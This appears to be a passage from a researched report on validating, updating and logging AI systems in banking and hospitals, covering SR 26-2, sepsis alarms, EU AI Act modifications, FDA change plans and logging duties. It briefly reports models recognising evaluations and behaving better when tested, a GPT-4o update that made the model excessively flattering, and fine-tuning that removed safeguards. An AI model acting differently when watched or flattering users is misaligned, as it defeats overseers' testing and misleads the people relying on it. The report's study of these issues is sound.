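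Regulators have put less weight on a validator's reporting line and pay than on the rigour of the review, although the first two are easier to check. A supervisor can find out in an afternoon who a validator reports to and what determines their bonus, but has to redo a good part of a review to judge its rigour. The regulators' approach has some merit, because a colleague who has built credit models may find more faults than an outsider who never has.

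They have also reduced the pressure to comply. SR 26-2 is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas SR 11-7 was aimed at those with $1 billion or more. A bank that doesn't follow the new guidance will face no "supervisory criticism" for that alone.

### Models that a bank buys

A bank that buys a model may never see its code or training data because the vendor treats them as trade secrets. SR 26-2 says the principles still apply. The bank should try to understand the model's design, development data and performance, have its own staff or an outside party validate the model, and keep comparing its output with real outcomes. It should also document and justify any customisation.

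Validation is harder when the vendor won't cooperate. A buyer can always do outcomes analysis, since it needs only the model's outputs and the bank's own records, but some outcomes take years to appear. A bank that buys a model for 30-year mortgages can't wait for the loans to reach the end of their terms, so it relies more heavily on the vendor's account of the design. In September 2026 the regulators also proposed new guidance on managing outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026), and in November they extended the comment period.

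### Why generative AI was left out

SR 26-2 covers AI as well as traditional statistical models, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them under its general risk management.

In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, told the government that the principles of model risk management should apply to banks' use of AI. It asked regulators to clarify how, which it preferred to a comprehensive overhaul of the rules (CBA, 2025). An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, reported that the American Bankers Association nevertheless welcomed SR 26-2, which excluded generative AI, as making room for responsible innovation. The piece accepted that SR 11-7 suited language models badly, but objected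 to removing a framework without replacing it and predicted that examiners would still ask banks how they test and challenge such systems. A second American Banker piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, read the exclusion as a response to the speed of change and argued that banks still had to govern these tools.

The critics have the stronger argument. Novelty is a good reason not to prescribe a particular test, but SR 26-2 prescribes very little. A general principle, such as having a competent outsider look for faults in the system, applies to a chatbot as well as to a credit score.

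OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the regulators would soon publish a request for information, a formal call for comments, that would also cover generative and agentic systems. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. Meanwhile, supervisors had begun questioning banks privately. In June, the Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that they wanted to understand how banks use AI and were not yet being prescriptive. By October, the questions included whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

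State officials wanted more. The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies' exclusion (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

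On 4 November the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its own examiners, announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC has used "super intelligence" to mean AI since an executive order in September. The framework, which OCC (2026) prepared with the help of AI, is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 excludes. The OCC suggests more independent validation where a failure would have worse consequences, however simple the technology. For example, a basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. SR 26-2 wouldn't cover the payment agent, because it doesn't count software that only follows fixed rules as a model.

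Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to systems whose outputs vary or whose suppliers keep updating them. The framework creates no new requirements. Banks can use it to anticipate examiners' questions, but it doesn't set a standard for acceptable answers.

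Supervisors elsewhere have been more willing to include AI. In Canada, OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions. It counts AI and machine-learning methods as models and defines separate roles for the owner, developer, reviewer and approver, though the owner may also be the developer. The accompanying letter adds that banks should ensure that third-party models are validated in proportion to their risk. In Britain, the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) took effect in May 2024 and covers banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. It keeps more of the older emphasis on independence. KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023) summarises it as asking for continuing independent challenge, and for whoever approves a model to make sure that staff act on the validators' recommendations.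 Singapore's guidelines, issued in October 2026, have the widest scope. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI, and come into force in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

### The same alarm where sepsis is rarer

Hospitals have no equivalent of SR 26-2, but they have the same problem with vendors' claims. Suppose a second, smaller hospital buys the same sepsis alarm, and the vendor's figures of 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity are exactly right at both hospitals. Only 2% of the second hospital's patients develop sepsis, compared with 5% at the first.

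The share of alerts that are correct is called the positive predictive value (PPV). If p is the share of patients who develop sepsis, then:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

For every 1,000 patients, the formula gives these results:

| | First hospital (5%) | Second hospital (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 16 |
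| False alerts | 95 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 30% | 14% |
| Nurse time per case found, at ten minutes an alert | 34 minutes | 71 minutes |

The alarm is equally accurate at both hospitals, but nurses at the second do twice the work for each case they find. They will also see six false alerts for every correct one, and may start to ignore all alerts. The second hospital could therefore reasonably refuse an alarm that the first could reasonably buy.

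Each hospital can work this out without testing the model, because it only has to know how common sepsis is among its patients. A local test is still necessary because sensitivity and specificity can change too. Sepsis is easier to spot in previously healthy people than in cancer patients, whose vital signs and blood results are often abnormal. Hospitals also measure temperature at different intervals, use different laboratory equipment and record diagnoses differently. The vendor's 80% is an average over the patients in its study and may not hold elsewhere.

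### How much testing is enough?

The first hospital could run the alarm silently for ten days, in which it would expect 10 cases of sepsis. If the alarm caught 8 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 44% to 97%. Ten cases are therefore too few to confirm the vendor's claim, because the alarm might catch nearly all cases or miss more than half.

If the system catches 80 of 100 cases, the interval narrows to between about 71% and 87%. The hospital has one case a day, so collecting 100 takes a little over three months. If the second hospital also admits 20 patients a day, it has one case every two and a half days and would need more than eight months.

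Testing the alarm on old records is quicker. The hospital could run it on the past year's 7,300 admissions in an afternoon and have about 365 cases to examine. It should then add a silent trial of a week or two to find problems in the live system that old records can't show, such as late laboratory results. The results from the old records would partly make up for the trial's small sample.

Someone also has to decide which patients had sepsis, and when it began. Doctors disagree about this more than one might expect, and billing codes are unreliable. If the hospital counts only patients whom its doctors diagnosed, it will leave out cases that both the doctors and the alarm missed, and the alarm will look better than it is.

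### The Epic Sepsis Model

A 2021 study shows how far local results can fall below a vendor's figures. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, included a sepsis model in its software, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

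*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (about 7%). The study used an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range.

The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised alerts for 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33%, its specificity was 83%, and 12% of its alerts were correct. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

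The Epic model produced these results because it separated patients with sepsis from those without it much less well than Epic had reported. Low prevalence can't explain them, since sepsis was more common in Michigan than in either invented hospital. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have been right in about 36% of its alerts there.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. This is a fair objection to the choice of threshold, which a hospital can change to get fewer false alerts or fewer missed cases. But changing the threshold doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently, and the study covered one hospital system.

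In October 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use. Relying on antibiotic orders had been a serious weakness, because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

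In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues measured how much this kind of timing matters by testing Epic's model again on University of Michigan patients. Its AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor first ordered a blood culture. The model was good at recognising patients whom doctors were already treating. A hospital that validated it without checking when each alert came could have concluded that it worked very well.

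Sepsis alarms can be useful, however. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed another system, TREWS, at five US hospitals. When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis were about 3 percentage points less likely to die in hospital than similar patients whose alerts nobody confirmed in that time. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so some of the difference may come from better-staffed wards, where patients would have done better anyway.

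### How many hospitals check?

In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their electronic health records. Of the hospitals using these models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

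A September 2025 data brief from the US government's health-technology office gave higher figures for 2024. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Some of the rise is probably real, since these tools had attracted a lot of attention in the meantime. But hospitals were describing their own practice, and one could answer yes after a statistician's three-month study or after a quick look at 50 charts.

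Nong and colleagues also found that local testing was more common at hospitals that had high profit margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. Small independent hospitals are less likely to test, and their patients may differ more from those in the vendor's data.

Testing for bias takes many more patients. Suppose 10% of the first hospital's sepsis patients belong to an ethnic minority. A study with 100 cases gives a decent estimate of overall sensitivity but will include only 10 from that group, so the interval for the group's sensitivity is again roughly 44% to 97%. A hospital that reports having "tested for bias" on a sample this small may have learned almost nothing. It would need nearly three years of records to collect 100 cases from the group. Alternatively, several hospitals could pool their data, or the vendor could publish results for each group from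 a much larger study.

### What language models add

The sepsis alarm is easier to test than the discharge-letter tool, which is built on a language model. The alarm always gives the same score for the same data, and a later diagnosis shows whether the score was right.

The tool's output varies even when the input stays the same. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a language model 1,000 times with its randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers. One good letter is therefore weak evidence that the tool works. If the tool leaves out a penicillin allergy in 5% of its attempts at a particular record, a tester who tries that record once has a 95% chance of missing the fault. The tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

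Testers need large samples to detect rare errors. Suppose a tester checks letters for 300 patients with a recorded penicillin allergy and finds that every letter mentions it. By a standard approximation, the highest plausible failure rate is then 3 divided by the number of tests, or 1%. If the hospital writes 730 letters a year for such patients, it could send out about seven without the warning. The hospital might accept that if its doctors omit the allergy more often, so it should count their omissions too.

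There is also no single correct letter. Two good doctors would write different ones, and a third might prefer either. Testers can partly get around this by checking facts that are right or wrong, such as allergies, doses and the date of the next appointment, but they still need people to judge whether the letter is clear and whether it gives a misleading impression. Many testers now ask a second language model to do the marking, which makes it practical to check thousands of letters. Someone still has to compare a sample of its marks with those of doctors, because otherwise the hospital is relying on another untested model.

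Published benchmarks are less useful than they seem because their questions and answers circulate online and end up in training data, so a model can score well by reproducing answers it was trained on. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real programming problems, after it found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce original solutions or other details for some tasks. The hospital's own patient records are a better test than most benchmarks because they have never been published.

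Scores can also depend on the format of a question. Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 68 medical exam questions and replaced the right answer with "none of the other answers". The accuracy of six language models fell by 9 to 38 percentage points. These models are now old and the question set was small, but a hospital that relies on exam results should still check how a model performs on tasks that don't resemble an exam.

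Finally, some models notice that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety testing before release less reliable.

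A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. This matters most for tests of dangerous or dishonest behaviour, but the hospital should guard against it too. It can run copies of real records through the normal screen, avoid invented patients with names like "Test Patient 4", and compare the results with a sample of letters from everyday use. If the tool does clearly worse on the ward, the earlier test was not fair, whatever the reason.

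### Testing the application with the people who use it

A language model's performance when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people do with it. Bean and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, and did no better than a control group that used whatever source they liked. Many left important details out of their descriptions or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the answer. Later models may ask better questions, but a developer can only show that by testing them with people.

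Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, whose results appeared in May 2025, was an early trial of this broader kind of testing. The AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that used generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms to test complete applications in sectors such as health care and finance. Participants often found that they had to create test data because they had none that was suitable, and that deciding what to test took a lot of work with people who knew the job. They also recommended testing the steps inside an application as well as its final output. For the discharge-letter tool, a tester would check whether the software retrieved the patient's allergy list before checking whether the letter mentioned it. If the letter left out an allergy, the tester could then tell whether to fix the search or the writing.

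The pilot showed that such testing is feasible, but it did not measure whether patients or customers were better off. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, came closer to measuring this. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, with and without an AI tool that reviewed clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

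OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, so it had an interest in the result. But unlike exam questions, the study covered ordinary patients and working clinicians. It also found that the benefit depended on how the clinics introduced the tool. Clinicians ignored many of the warnings at first, and Penda had to coach them and track their responses. The study would be much weaker evidence for a hospital that used the same software without the coaching.

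## Updates and modifications: when approval must be renewed

A validation result applies to the version that was tested. A hospital may have good evidence for version 1 of its sepsis alarm, but if the vendor retrains the model or moves the alert threshold, the nurses are using version 2. At some point the old evidence no longer applies, and someone has to decide whether to test and approve the system again.

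Regulators can judge a change by its size or by its effect. The European Commission uses size for general-purpose models. Its 2025 guidelines treat a modified model as new if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses what this test means for contracts. Companies can apply the test in advance, but the computing power a change takes is a poor guide to how it affects behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues bypassed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards against harmful requests by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20.

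### The AI Act's test

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its assessed intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system that has been substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, even if only the organisation already using it, such as a hospital, will continue to use it.

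"Affect" is broad enough that even a change that improves accuracy could arguably count. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, suggests a narrower reading. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reduces the guide's criteria to a rule of thumb that a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and calls for new protective measures. The guide also lets manufacturers skip tests on aspects that the change does not alter. That helps if the vendor changes the alarm's sound, but much less if it retrains the model, because retraining can alter any of the model's outputs.

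Changes of purpose can be just as hard to classify. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs and later uses it to choose employees for promotion, adding performance reviews as input. This is probably a substantial modification. If the retailer only extends the software to applicants for all its other jobs, it is unclear whether the change is substantial. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on modifications in June 2026 and appears not to have published them since.

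### Changes the provider planned

Under Article 43(4), changes to systems that "continue to learn" after sale, and to their performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The sepsis model doesn't learn on the ward, so this exemption doesn't seem to cover it. But the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes of any kind, so a yearly retraining that the vendor plans in advance probably doesn't count as one either.

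*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. A vendor might write that it "will retrain the model periodically to improve accuracy" and then treat every later version as planned. That description shouldn't be enough, because nobody can assess the risks of a change described so loosely. A more careful vendor can choose how many planned changes to include in the first assessment. A broader assessment costs more at the start but may make several later ones unnecessary.

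The alarm must also comply with EU device law, which has no provision for change plans yet. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* that an update to an AI device may trigger a new assessment, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell models that never change. The Commission proposed adding change plans to device law in December 2025, and legislators were still negotiating in August 2026. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but note that they cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies.

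### Systems sold before the deadline

A different test applies to systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin. Under the amended Article 111, they lose their exemption only if there are "significant changes in their designs". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) paraphrases this as "substantially modified", but the two phrases may not mean the same thing. The definition of substantial modification compares a change with what the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment. An alarm first sold in July 2028 will never have had an assessment under the AI Act, so there is nothing to compare a later change with.

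Article 111 has no exception for planned changes either. The preamble (in the Future of Life Institute copy) doesn't specify whether new model weights inside the same software count as a design change, so a vendor that retrains its alarm every year could lose the exemption.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

In the United States, Congress gave the FDA power in December 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The plan has three parts:

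1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on data from a new type of scanner.
2. **Modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It also has to show which part of the protocol covers each change.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

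The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application. If an update fails the tests in the protocol, the maker can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new application. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan does not give blanket permission for a device to keep learning by itself, acquire new intended uses or have its model replaced.

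Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, has gone through the process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to reach the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training, and checked before release that it did not perform unacceptably worse than the old version in any subgroup.

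The FDA first finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024, and its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the August version. The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which covers devices in general, was still a draft in May 2026.

Most makers have not used these plans. Of the 168 AI devices the FDA cleared or approved in 2024, 28 (about 17%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, and 15 of those were in radiology. The makers applied before the guidance was final, so the share may have risen since. Newer examples include Koios DS 3.8, which analyses ultrasound images and was cleared in July 2026. But *AEGIS*, which counts more than 1,500 authorised AI devices, reports that makers generally lock their models after authorisation.

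### A plan for retraining the sepsis alarm

A short plan for the hospital's alarm might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Changes | Once a year, the vendor may retrain the model on newer records and reset the alert threshold. The task, the patients and the types of input stay the same. |
| Data | The vendor trains on older records. The hospital's statistician tests the result on the latest year's 7,300 admissions, which the developers have not seen. |
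| Acceptance threshold | The new version catches at least 292 of the 365 sepsis cases (80%), and no fewer than the current version does. It gives false alerts for at most 693 of the other 6,935 patients (10%). |
| Release | The new version runs silently for two weeks. The chief medical officer then signs the release. |
| Rollback | The old version stays installed for 90 days. The hospital returns to it the same day if the new one misses 12 or more sepsis cases in any 30 days, or stops scoring patients for over an hour. |
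| Impact | The main benefit is a better fit to current patients. The main risk is that the model learns from records that the alarm itself has influenced. |

The risk in the last row can arise even when the alarm works. Suppose a nurse responds to an alert and early antibiotics stop an infection before it becomes sepsis. The hospital's records will then show a patient who triggered an alert but didn't have sepsis. A model trained on enough of these records will learn not to raise alerts for such patients. Before retraining, the hospital could ask doctors to review a sample of treated patients and correct the labels.

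Chance also affects the acceptance test. A new version with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail nearly half the time because it would catch fewer than the required 292 of the 365 cases. If the plan required only 280, that version would pass about 95% of the time, but a version with a true sensitivity of 75% would also pass about a quarter of the time. The stricter threshold seems better here, because the hospital can keep using the old version if the new one fails.

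The rollback rule has a similar trade-off. With about 30 sepsis cases in 30 days, an alarm with 80% sensitivity should miss about 6. By chance, it would miss 12 or more in roughly one 30-day period in a hundred. If its true miss rate had doubled to 40%, the rule would detect this within the first 30 days slightly more than half the time. The hospital could set a threshold lower than 12, but it would then switch back more often when the alarm had not got worse.

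### A lower threshold and an edited prompt

Suppose the hospital lowers the alert threshold outside the plan, without changing the code or the model. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%, and specificity falls from 90% to 80%. Over ten days, the alarm catches 9 of the 10 sepsis cases instead of 8, but it gives 38 false alerts instead of 19. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, nurses now need almost eight hours for these checks, up from four and a half.

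If the vendor provided a threshold setting and assessed this part of its range, the change was foreseen and the hospital can go ahead. If not, the system no longer has the specificity that the vendor declared, and the nurses who oversee it have far more to check. These are good grounds for calling the modification substantial, and the hospital could then become the provider.

The discharge-letter tool has a system prompt, instructions that the software sends to the language model with each request. A doctor who finds the letters too long adds "keep every letter under 200 words". The tool then starts leaving out penicillin allergies, which did not happen in any of the 300 letters the hospital tested. If the tool isn't high-risk, the AI Act requires no reassessment. But the hospital tested the tool with the old prompt, so it should run the 300 records again. It should also store the prompt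 as a numbered version that only named staff can edit.

### A new tool for the pharmacy agent

An agent's abilities depend on which tools it can combine. The pharmacy agent can already email suppliers. If the hospital also lets it read patient records, it could paste a patient's name and diagnosis into an order, even though each tool works properly on its own. An agent with five tools has ten possible pairs, and a sixth tool adds five more. Testing only the new tool would miss these combinations.

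CERRE gives extra tools and greater autonomy as examples of changes that may affect a high-risk system's compliance. The pharmacy agent was probably not high-risk to begin with, so what matters is whether the new tool changes its purpose. The agent might use the records to rank patients without being asked. CERRE considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to this, because the rule assumes that somebody chose the new purpose. The hospital can avoid this legal question by repeating its tests of forbidden actions and renewing the agent's authorisation whenever it adds a tool.

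### When a supplier changes the model

Suppose the vendor builds its next alarm on a large company's language model, and that company replaces the model without telling anyone. The definition of substantial modification doesn't depend on who makes the change. If the change affects accuracy and the vendor did not plan for it in its assessment, the vendor may be selling a substantially modified system without knowing it.

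*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) shows how such changes can break an application. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same programming tasks and found that the share of answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor correctly attributed the drop to formatting marks that the newer version added around its code, not to a loss of programming ability. Software that passed the answers straight to another program would still have failed.

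Many suppliers let customers pin a version, which means requesting a particular dated model instead of the latest one. This stops the supplier from replacing the model overnight, but not from changing the software and hardware that run it. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained that infrastructure faults had made its models' answers worse for several weeks. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Pinning would not have prevented this, because the model itself had not changed.

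A pinned model also misses later safety fixes, and its supplier will eventually retire it. In 2025, Anthropic's policy promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. That would be enough time for the hospital to rerun 300 discharge letters, which takes about 50 hours if a doctor spends ten minutes on each. The alarm's vendor would probably need longer if a notified body had to assess the replacement.

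The AI Act has few rules on how companies should tell each other about modifications, according to CERRE. It does require a written agreement between the vendor and its supplier, which the vendor can use to ask for advance notice and a period when both versions are available. With notice, the vendor knows when to test, but the supplier can't predict how a new model will affect sepsis alerts, so the vendor still needs its own set of patient records to run through both versions. The hospital also needs to know which version it has. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that local staff track the installed version and check that each change stays within the authorised plan.

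The change can also start in another product. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alert afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its scores under an approved plan, and they become more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores unlike those it was validated on, so its alerts may get worse although nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, and only the hospital can test the two systems together.

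### Small changes that add up

Suppose a change plan lets each new version be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the last. After five updates, the alarm's sensitivity could fall from 80% to 70% even though every version passed. The hospital might not detect any single drop from its figures, because an estimate from a year's 365 cases has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Comparing each new version with the original approved version, as well as with the last, would stop the decline. Fibresolve's plan partly does this by keeping the original targets.

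Changes that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. The combined update had done well in standard tests, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery, so testing the combined version helps only if the tests measure the behaviour that goes wrong.

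CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. It also warns about the cost and wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. The suggestion is sensible, although Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which gave support or input to the series that includes the paper, would benefit from a light regime. A hospital can achieve much the same by letting its authorisation expire every year, so that someone must review all the changes together.

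### What a slow approval costs

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, warns that without good change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. The hospital can estimate the harm from such a delay. Suppose the vendor finds a fix that raises the sepsis alarm's sensitivity from 80% to 85%. With one sepsis case a day, the alarm would miss about 9 cases during a six-month reassessment that the fixed version would have caught.

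Releasing updates without a check can do more harm. If a bad update cuts sensitivity to 70% and nobody notices for six months, the alarm misses about 18 additional cases. A version that bad would almost never pass the plan's test on 365 old cases, and delaying a good fix for the two-week silent trial adds less than one missed case. For changes that a vendor can foresee, a quick test agreed in advance is therefore much better than either a full reassessment or no check.

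Urgent repairs are harder to plan for. If someone discovers that outsiders can switch off the alarm, the vendor can't wait two weeks. The Blue Guide allows manufacturers to treat software updates and repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, which should cover a narrow security patch. A vendor that bundles the patch with a retrained model can't make that argument for the combined update, so it should release the patch separately.

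## Logging: what must be recorded and kept

A hospital that suspects an update has made its sepsis alarm worse needs to know which version scored each patient and when. It can find this in a log, which automatically records events in a running system and the time of each one.

If a family asks what the alarm did at 3 a.m. on 14 March, the hospital has to look in the log, because its other records contain different information. Technical documentation describes how the vendor designed and tested the alarm, and is the same for every customer. A performance metric such as 80% sensitivity summarises hundreds of cases, so nobody can work back from it to one patient. An explanation gives the reason for an output, for example that a fast pulse and low blood pressure raised the score. Some systems log explanations, but many log only the inputs and the score.

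### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out the basic duty. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
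- helping the deployer monitor it in use

For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list what a log entry must contain. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an AI tool for finding compliance gaps, treats six fields as mandatory: system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags. These are sensible fields to log, but the list doesn't come from Article 12.

The article lists specific data to record only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition that compares passers-by with a watchlist. These systems must at least be able to record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

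Suppose a camera at a railway station scans 20,000 faces in a day and reports 12 matches. If the operator logs only the required minimum, an auditor can examine those 12 images and count how many innocent people the system flagged, but can't measure its sensitivity, because the log doesn't show how many wanted people it missed. Measuring that would require the operator to keep images of thousands of people who aren't suspected of anything. The legislators were probably right not to demand this.

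Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6), on the AI Act Service Desk page, requires the same of deployers. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial law already requires.

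Providers and deployers have these duties only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The hospital will usually have to keep the sepsis alarm's logs if the alarm runs on its own servers, and the vendor will if it runs in the vendor's cloud. If the vendor builds its next alarm on another company's language model, that company may hold some useful records that neither the vendor nor the hospital controls. The vendor should therefore ask for access to them in the written agreement the Act requires it to have with its supplier.

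Article 12 also concerns what a system can record. It does not require the hospital to keep logging switched on, and Article 26(6) covers only logs that exist. A hospital that turned logging off would probably still break the law, because it must follow the instructions for use and monitor the alarm according to them. But this depends on the vendor having written sensible instructions.

### Two drafts that would fill in the details

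European standards writers are preparing EN 18229-1 to give providers more precise rules on logging. It refers to the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 for much of the technical detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 the public enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. Neither standard appears to have been published by early December. The requirements described here come from drafts and may change, and following them gives no presumption of conformity yet.

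CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of EN 18229-1, bases the choice of which events to log on the provider's risk analysis. The provider identifies hazardous situations, meaning circumstances that expose people to possible harm, and decides how much of the system's behaviour an investigator must be able to reconstruct. The draft then sets additional requirements according to the type of harm. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, such as a laboratory result that fails to arrive. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties start.

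That definition would help in the case of the patient who died without an alert. The alarm never sounded, so a log of alerts would contain nothing about this patient at all. The vendor could instead work through the hazards one by one:

| Hazard | Event to log |
|---|---|
| The model uses old data | No laboratory result has arrived in the past hour |
| Nurses ignore alerts | Nobody has opened an alert after 30 minutes |
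| Managers use scores to ration beds | Someone sorts or exports the patient list by score |
| Someone changes the system without a new assessment | The threshold or model version changes |

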